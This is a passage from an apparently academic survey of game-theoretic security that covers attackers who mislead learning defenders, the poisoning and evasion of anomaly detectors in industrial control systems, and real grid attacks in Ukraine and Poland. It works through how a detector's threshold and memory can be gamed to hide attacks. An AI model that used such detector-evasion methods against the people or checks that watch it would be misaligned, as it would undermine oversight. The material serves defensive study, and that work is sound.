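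A fully rational attacker can exploit this by making mistakes on purpose. Suppose that he makes 50 attacks per step in the original two-target game, and that the guard first splits time equally between A and B. If the attacker hits only A in the first step, he earns 50. The defender then infers a very high λ and changes to the one-shot odds, so his next 50 attacks earn 33.3. If he instead divides the first 50 attacks equally, he earns only 37.5, but the defender infers λ = 0, meaning that he picks targets at random. Her best response is to keep the guard at A, where she loses twice as much from a break-in. The attacker then puts his next 50 attacks on B and earns 50, for a total of 87.5 instead of 83.3.

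Nguyen and Sinha (2023), in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, compute such plans for longer games and for other behaviour models. The attacker chooses the number of attacks zₜₙ on each target n at each step t so as to maximise

Σₜ Σₙ zₜₙ · Uₙ(xₜ)

subject to three conditions:

- the defender's model parameters at step t are the best fit to everything before t
- the patrol xₜ is her best choice given those parameters
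- the attacker makes no more than a fixed number of attacks per step

The first two conditions are optimisation problems, and each depends on earlier attacks and patrols. The researchers let the attack counts take fractional values and improve the whole plan in small steps. For each count, they work out how a slight increase would change the fitted parameters, then the patrol, and then the attacker's later payoffs. No formula gives the first two effects, so the program simulates the defender's calculation and tracks how a small change passes through it. After each step, it moves the plan to the nearest one within the attack limit. This finds only a local optimum, so the researchers repeat the search from several starting points.

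In 60 random games with 12 targets and four steps, an attacker who correctly assumed that the defender used quantal response earned an average of 1.03 per step. When he made the same assumption but she used SUQR, a model that combines several features of each target, he earned 0.41. When she used SHARP, which adds a distorted perception of probabilities, he earned 0.20. When both sides played the one-shot Stackelberg equilibrium, he earned 0.03.

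Guessing the defender's model wrong can also hurt the attacker. An attacker who prepared for SHARP, the most complex of the three models, did worse than at equilibrium when the defender was using quantal response. Nguyen and Sinha therefore recommend that an attacker who doesn't know the defender's model assume a simple one.

The gap between 1.03 and 0.03 probably overstates the value of the pretence. The baseline defender plays the equilibrium and doesn't learn, so some of the gain may come from facing a defender who prepares for mistakes that a rational attacker doesn't have to make. Testing a rational attacker who never pretends against the same learning defender would show how much of the gain comes from the pretence.

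The attacker's average gain per step was smaller over eight steps than over four. Late in the game, a false attack has little time to benefit the attacker and adds little to a long record. But Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, found no such decline against a cruder learner, who always plays whatever would have done best against the opponent's past moves. The deception bonus is how much more a player can earn by deceiving the learner than by publicly committing to the best fixed odds. In random games, this bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. This may be because the learner changes moves abruptly when two options are nearly tied, so a single move by the opponent can change the learner's choice even after a long history.

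In the two-target game, such a guard would settle into the predictable cycle of two nights at A and one at B, which lets the attacker double his gain. The deception bonus was much larger in random zero-sum games than in other random games, where the players' interests partly overlap. Ahmadi and colleagues also proved that finding even a roughly optimal deception against this learner is NP-hard, but this gives the defender little protection because an attacker can do well without the best plan. If the learner remembers only recent rounds and the attacker has few possible moves, a fairly fast method guarantees the attacker at least half of the best possible payoff.

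False evidence can come from several attackers as well as from one. Chen and colleagues describe a sequence of attacker types that leads a defender who relies on past frequencies to choose badly again and again, so her regret grows in proportion to the length of the game.

Randomised learning rules are harder to exploit, but an ordinary no-regret guarantee doesn't rule out exploitation. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews proofs that an opponent can earn more against some no-regret learners than by committing to fixed odds. Against a learner with no swap regret, the opponent can gain at most a vanishing amount over that commitment. Such a learner could not have gained by replacing one of her moves with another every time she used it. But avoiding swap regret doesn't give the defender the benefits of committing first, so the police chief would still end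 up with 0.2 a day.

### Poisoning a detector

Intrusion detectors often learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something differs too much from it. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied how an attacker can corrupt the data such a detector learns from, so that it later misses a real attack. They tested several such methods against a detector that picks out the main patterns in its data, and developed a defence.

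Gradual poisoning is easiest to see in a detector that tracks only an average. Suppose the average starts at 100, each new reading makes up 10% of the updated average, and an alarm sounds if a reading is more than 10 above the current average. An attacker who keeps every reading exactly 10 above the average raises it by 1 each time. After 40 readings the average is 140, and a reading of 150 passes without an alarm.

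The designer can slow the attacker down by halving the alarm margin, which raises the number of readings needed to 90 but produces more false alarms. She can also give every reading since installation equal weight. If the detector has processed 100 readings, the attacker needs about 5,400 more, because each new reading moves the average less than the one before. But the detector also becomes equally slow to adjust to a real change, such as a new production schedule.

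*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) later tested the idea on neural networks that monitor industrial plants and keep training on new data. Gradually poisoning a simulated signal hid attacks up to a certain size. The number of false readings needed grew in proportion to the size of the attack, as in the example with the 10% weight.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) examines three countermeasures. Lowering the alarm threshold works but eventually causes false alarms. Running the detector on longer sequences of readings also helps, and lowers its general detection score by only 2–4%. The third countermeasure runs two detectors, one on short sequences and one on long, so that the attacker has to mislead both at once.

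An attacker can also exploit a detector's memory without changing what it treats as normal. Industrial systems often compare each reading with the prediction of a physical model and add up the differences:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − b)

In this rule, rₜ is the difference at time t, b is an allowance for ordinary noise, and an alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit τ. The sum catches small, persistent errors that a check on single readings would miss. But an attacker who knows the rule can bring S up to τ and then keep each difference at exactly b, hiding a total error of τ + nb over n steps.

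Suppose the readings show the flow into a tank, with b at 1 litre a minute and τ at 10 litres. The attacker can hide 1,450 litres in a day, and the alarm limit τ accounts for only 10 of them. Reducing b therefore helps the defender far more than reducing τ, but if b is smaller than the average noise, S drifts upward even without an attack and causes false alarms.

How much harm this does depends on the plant. In a tank, the error builds up until the tank overflows, whereas a self-correcting process may only settle at a slightly wrong level. Measuring how much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm, at a given false alarm rate, is therefore a more useful test of such a detector than counting the known attacks it catches.

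### Learning with a delay

The haulage firm's pretence pays because the chief reacts to it the next day. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, have the defender wait D rounds before she uses what an attack has taught her. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker's discount factor is δ, everything he can earn after the delay is worth at most δᴰ/(1 − δ) to him today. He will therefore never give up more than that to mislead her. To keep the amount below ε, it is enough to wait

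D = (1/(1 − δ)) · ln(1/(ε(1 − δ)))

rounds. If δ is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, the delay is 53 rounds. For a more patient attacker with δ = 0.99, it is about 760.

Suppose the chief waits 53 days between changes and the firm's δ is 0.9. At an inspection rate of 12.5%, the firm would lose 0.075 a day by obeying the limit, which is more than it could gain by pretending, so it speeds and reveals that the rate is too low. At rates between 15% and 20%, it may still pretend, because it would lose less than 0.05 a day. The chief should therefore add five percentage points to her estimate. If the estimate was right, the police lose 0.015 a day on the extra inspections. They lose more from the delay, because narrowing the range to less than five points takes five steps, or about nine months.

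Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this loss by having the defender test a new defence in only one round of each waiting period and use the best one she knows in the others. They also speed up the search. Among defences that waste no protection on targets the attacker would ignore, the best one for the defender also gives the attacker his lowest payoff. When he attacks a target, she can therefore infer that it needs at least about as much protection as it had. She raises its minimum accordingly and next tries a defence in the middle of the remaining range. With n targets, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to n, whereas the best earlier method needed about n³.

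Ignoring smaller factors, her total regret over T rounds grows like n · (log T + 1/(1 − δ)). If she doesn't know δ, she can run several searches with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, but this multiplies her regret by another factor of log T. As δ approaches 1, the necessary delay grows without limit, so this method offers no protection against an attacker who cares about next year as much as today. The delay also slows her response when the attacker's aims really change.

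Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, show that no learning rule can avoid this problem entirely. In their model, a leader sets incentives for a follower and estimates his private type from noisy observations of his actions. A budget C limits the follower's total manipulation, measured as the sum of squared differences between his actions and his honest responses. For the best possible learning rule, worst-case regret over T rounds grows like the larger of log T and C, up to a maximum proportional to T. A follower whose budget allows a fixed amount of manipulation in every round can therefore keep the leader's average regret per round from falling to zero.

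The proof relies on the accuracy of the leader's learning rule. If the rule can reliably tell two types apart, one type can profit by imitating the other, because the rule will classify him as the type he imitates. Manipulation can also help the leader by accident. In one of Güçlü and colleagues' examples, her learning rule is biased, and a small amount of manipulation moves her estimate closer to the truth. A larger manipulation budget makes her worse off again.

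### Refusing to learn

A defender who commits to fixed odds can't be misled, because nothing the attacker does will change those odds. In some games, she does as well this way as she would by learning. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result about a seller who repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer without knowing what it is worth to him. If the buyer is as patient as the seller, no pricing policy that learns from his decisions earns more than the best fixed price.

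They show that this result depends on special features of pricing. Suppose the item is worth 8, 35 or 96 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, or choose among these prices at random. Her best fixed policy has an average price of 35 and earns 23.3 a round. Over two rounds, she earns 26.2 a round if she first charges 61 and drops to an average of 35 only when the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 96 gains 70 by buying twice at 61 but only 61 by holding out for the lower price, so he has no reason to pretend that he values it less.

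Whether the buyer gains by holding out depends on when the seller lowers the price. Over three rounds, if a refusal in the first round lowered the price in both later ones, the same buyer would gain 122 by holding out and only 105 by buying every time. If the seller instead lowers the price only in the last round, holding out earns him 96, so he does better by buying honestly every time. Albert and colleagues use the same idea in their general proof, where the leader watches the follower for most of the game and acts on what she has learned only in the final round, after he has already borne the losses from any pretence.

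They also give a condition under which such a policy beats every fixed one if the game lasts long enough. With five moves on each side, 40 of 100 random games met it when the follower had two possible types, and 71 of 100 when he had five. Learning can also help in games that don't meet the condition, so these figures are minimums for how often learning helps. The figures apply to a leader who knows the odds of each type and wants the best average result. According to the paper, earlier research found that a leader who wants the best worst-case result generally gains nothing by learning.

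## How well do these models match real attackers and defenders?

Lee and colleagues built the grid model to predict what people will do. Backhaus and colleagues then used its predictions to estimate what a generator is worth, so wrong predictions about human behaviour could lead to a poorly designed power line. Lee and colleagues call their results promising because the results match expectations of how a real cyber battle would unfold, but they had no records of real operators or intruders for comparison.

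### Assumptions in place of data

Lee and colleagues say fitting the model to human data is perhaps the most important next step. They chose the players' goals, the level-0 rules and the memory numbers themselves, although they say that memories should in principle come from knowledge of the job or interviews with experts. Backhaus and colleagues suggest experiments with people as another source. They also note that a human operator can watch only a few readings at once, whereas the operator in their model takes in all of his readings every minute.

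The players also learn in a way that is hard to reconcile with the people they represent. Lee and colleagues want to model players with little or no experience of the situation, yet the level-1 operator learns his policy by playing through many simulated attacks. A real operator who has never met an intruder hasn't had that practice. Lee and colleagues point to neuroscience, where researchers use reinforcement learning to help describe habits and conditioning. But habits come from repetition, and an operator may face only one such attack in his career.

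A model could match human behaviour well but be wrong about the reasons for it. The level-1 operator resists drift-and-strike by leaving the substation voltage at 1.02, but a distracted operator would do the same, as would one who avoids tap changes to spare the equipment. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change something that matters to only one of them, such as the range of the generator that the intruder controls.

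Lee and colleagues doubted that laboratory experiments with real grid operators could supply enough data, so they proposed an online version of the game for students, researchers and power engineers. They also wanted to compare their model with others. Equilibrium models need too much computation for a game of this size, so the comparison would have to use simplified versions.

### Level-k drivers and pilots

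Researchers have tested the same combination of level-k reasoning and reinforcement learning on drivers and pilots, who leave far more records than intruders do. Albaba and Yildiz describe a simulated five-lane motorway with up to 125 cars. Each driver sees the car in front and the nearest cars in the neighbouring lanes. Drivers can keep their speed, speed up or slow down (gently or hard), or move one lane left or right. Their reward depends on collisions, speed, the distance to the car ahead and effort.

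The level-k drivers fitted recordings from the US-101 freeway better than a model that gave every move the same probability, though with varying success. This is a low standard, because a driver choosing randomly among the seven moves would change lanes in two of every seven decisions, on average. The researchers also tested the model on the same recordings they had used to decide which distances count as close or far and how strongly drivers accelerate and brake.

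Albaba and Yildiz had no recordings of pilots sharing the sky with unmanned aircraft, so they compared their simulated pilots with an existing model from Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, that was supported by data. In the encounter they show, the pilots' decisions and the smallest distance between the aircraft were similar in both models, and they refer to further comparisons in earlier work. They also see it as an advantage that a modeller can adjust the pilots' rewards if the model doesn't fit new data. This flexibility makes a later match less convincing unless the modeller fixes the rewards before testing them on fresh data.

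People vary more than simple rules allow. Albaba and Yildiz cite a finding that only 13% of pilots' reactions matched the pilot model that engineers used to develop a standard collision-avoidance system.

Level-k reasoning may also suit traffic better than it suits intrusions. Drivers on a motorway are mostly strangers who meet briefly, so they have little chance to learn each other's habits. They rarely gain from misleading each other, whereas an intruder often gains from misleading a defender.

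### People in the role of poachers

*A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) provides more direct evidence about attackers, from an experiment in which people played a security game repeatedly over several weeks. The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each player acted as a poacher and chose where to place a snare in a park of 25 squares, nine of which were guarded by one ranger each. Players saw a map of the chance that a ranger was in each square, along with the reward for success and the penalty for getting caught.

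The experiment had 20 settings, which differed in where the animals lived and how the defender chose the patrols. Between 42 and 49 people played the first round of each setting, and an average of 38 completed all five rounds. In most settings, the researchers fitted a model to the players' choices after each round, used it to compute new patrol odds, and showed these to the same players.

Players who had succeeded attacked a similar square in the next round 75.2% of the time, compared with 52.45% for players who had failed. Similar squares had roughly the same chance of a ranger, number of animals, penalty and distance from the player's starting point. The computer placed the rangers at random using the odds shown on the map, so an earlier success gave the player no information beyond those odds. A player maximising his expected payoff would have ignored it, but people seem to use such memories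 anyway.

The gap may overstate the effect of success. People who prefer lightly guarded squares succeed more often, and if they are also more consistent, they would widen the gap without reacting to their results. Comparing players who succeeded with players who failed on squares with identical features would help separate the two explanations.

Players also misjudged probabilities. Kar and colleagues describe the perceived chance of meeting a ranger by

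f(p) = a·pᵇ / (a·pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ)

where p is the true chance, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. In one first round, a was 1.2 and b was 1.6. With those values, players treat a 25% chance as about 17% and a 75% chance as about 87%. Without this correction, the fitted model implied that rangers attracted poachers. A defender who believes this will choose a fixed patrol, and poachers can then attack the unguarded squares without risk.

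SHARP, the researchers' own model, includes the distorted probabilities and the effect of past results. It scores each kind of square by subtracting failures from successes and dividing by the number of attacks. In one of the researchers' examples, a perfect record in the first round makes a square about three times as likely to be attacked, relative to squares whose scores haven't changed.

The researchers compared SHARP with three other fitted models, all of which allowed for distorted probabilities but not for past results, and with maximin, which protects the defender against the worst case and needs no model of people. The results show that when data is scarce, using a poor model of people can be worse than using none. In the second round, every fitted model except SHARP did worse than maximin. In one park, the defender's average payoff was −5.26 with the simplest fitted model, −0.18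 with maximin and −0.10 with SHARP. In another park, the simplest model needed all five rounds to make up its early losses, and the other two models that ignored past results never did.

A version of the model behind PAWS, a program for planning wildlife patrols, did worst overall. It fits a separate set of preferences to every attack. Fang and colleagues criticise this practice with the example of a poacher who slightly prefers the less guarded of two almost equally guarded areas, but happens to attack the other one. The preferences that best fit this single attack are those of someone who always goes where a guard is most likely to be. Fang and colleagues instead assign probabilities to several possible sets of preferences and update them by Bayes' rule. Their criticism may explain the model's poor result, but Kar and colleagues didn't test this.

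Kar and colleagues' experiment doesn't test Fang and colleagues' model of memory. In that model, poachers respond to a weighted average of recent patrol odds, and the defender knows both the weights and how many rounds the poachers remember. In the experiment, players could always see the current odds, and they carried forward their own success or failure. The result supports giving attackers a memory, but it doesn't support giving them the outdated beliefs that let a ranger catch more snares by switching areas.

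The players were also online workers, who earned an average of $7.60. Their attacks didn't change the park, so they couldn't prepare a square to gain more from it later. The experiment therefore shows how people react to results but not how well they plan ahead. Only the attackers were people, and in Hammar and Stadler's intrusion tests both sides were programs.

### Preparation for real grid attacks

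Records of real intrusions show the order and timing of an attacker's moves, but rarely how the attacker reasoned about the operator. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert, describes unscheduled outages at Ukrainian power companies on 23 December 2015. About 225,000 customers of three companies lost power for several hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). That report draws on public information and comes from E-ISAC, which shares security information within the North American electricity industry.

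The attackers first emailed infected office documents to company staff. They stole passwords from the business networks and used them to enter the control networks through remote-access connections. Nobody appears to have been monitoring the control networks continuously, and E-ISAC judged that the attackers could have studied them for six months or more. They then struck all three companies within 30 minutes, using the companies' own control software to cut the power. Their malicious programs helped them get in and delayed repairs, but didn't cause the outages.

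E-ISAC considers the long reconnaissance the attackers' strongest capability. That reconnaissance also makes level-k reasoning a doubtful fit. Lee and colleagues' model is meant for players who don't yet know each other, but a hidden intruder can get to know the operators by watching them for months, while they don't know he is there.

The attacks on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 are documented in more detail. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by Poland's national incident-response team, CERT Polska, covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published that August, added a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The first group of attacks was formally attributed to Russia's Federal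 Security Service in July 2026, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska didn't attribute the attack on the smaller plant.

The main steps in 2025 were:

| Date | Place | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| March to July | Large plant | Looked for industrial control systems and copied the database of user accounts |
| 8 December | Wind and solar farms | Changed settings on control computers to allow remote commands |
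| 18 to 25 December | Smaller plant | Scanned the network, tried passwords and connected to three industrial controllers |
| 25 December | Wind and solar farms | Scanned networks and tried to log in to controllers |
| 29 December | All sites | Attacked controllers, network equipment and computers |

CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attackers were active at the large plant in spring and in late 2025. At the other sites, the preparation still lasted days or weeks and did no visible damage before the final day. This fits the definition of a multi-step attack, and it is much closer to the foothold example and Huang and Zhu's phases of an intrusion than to a series of one-minute moves.

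In both countries, the attackers prepared by gaining access and information. Neither country's records describe them gradually getting operators to move the grid into a weaker state before a strike. The Polish farms are the closest real counterpart to the generator in the grid model. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk of disruption, but they disabled the controllers that connected the farms to the grid operators, and the farms kept producing electricity.

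The attackers also reset the firewalls they had used to get in, giving up that access. The intruder in Lee and colleagues' model never loses control of his generator, and because his policy is fixed, he can't wait until a chosen day to act.

Two cases are too few to conclude that nobody has tried a drift, a slow change to a generator's output. Investigators look mainly at computer logs, where such a change might seem routine. The attack could also end in a voltage disturbance that engineers blame on the weather or faulty equipment.

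The attackers responded to the defenders differently in the two cases. In Ukraine, they varied their tactics to suit each company. At the large Polish plant, security software stopped a file-destroying program on more than 100 machines after the program began to change decoy files. The attackers tried a slightly altered version the same day and failed again. At the farms, they damaged devices in order of network address, and when an attack on one device failed, they did not attack the later addresses in that part of the network. This looks more like a fixed routine than a best response to the defender.

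The grid model does reflect one aim of these attacks, because its intruder also gains from a slow recovery. In Ukraine, the attackers erased disks and damaged communication devices beyond repair. In Poland, they changed passwords and gave devices unreachable addresses. The model's intruder can't interfere with the operator's controls in these ways.

### What the operators could see

In Lee and colleagues' model, the operator receives correct voltage readings throughout the attack. In the real cases, the attackers interfered with what the defenders could see or hear. In Ukraine, they made thousands of calls to one company's call centre, so customers could not report outages. In Poland, the grid operators lost contact with the farms.

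The attackers could often see a lot. At the smaller Polish plant, they opened the control system's web page before the attack and again at the end of it, probably to check the damage. The intruder in the grid model has no such view of the operator's side.

The attackers were active in the smaller plant's network from about 5:30 until 10:10 on the morning of the attack. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down at about 7:00, and staff began repairs half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network. Customers didn't lose heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way, so the staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks.

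Bayes' rule shows how much such outside information can matter. Suppose the staff thought a contractor's mistake 50 times as likely as an attack, which puts the probability of an attack at about 2%. If news of the other attacks multiplies the odds of an attack by 100, the probability rises to 67%. The operator in the grid model never gets this kind of evidence because he learns only from his own line.

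The operator in Backhaus and colleagues' model at least allows for an intruder. Lee and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty from unawareness, where a player doesn't know that something is possible, and leave unawareness for later work. The smaller plant's operator may have been closer to unawareness. The attackers reached the plant from a wind farm through a private mobile network, a route that CERT Polska had not seen in any earlier attack.

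The defenders also lost part of their memory when staff repaired the controllers by resetting them and reloading their programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The attackers damaged the device they had used to enter the plant, then reset the wind farm's router and firewall. Investigators could still reconstruct much of the route because the router's older software kept its event log through the reset. In the grid model, the intruder cannot erase the operator's memory.
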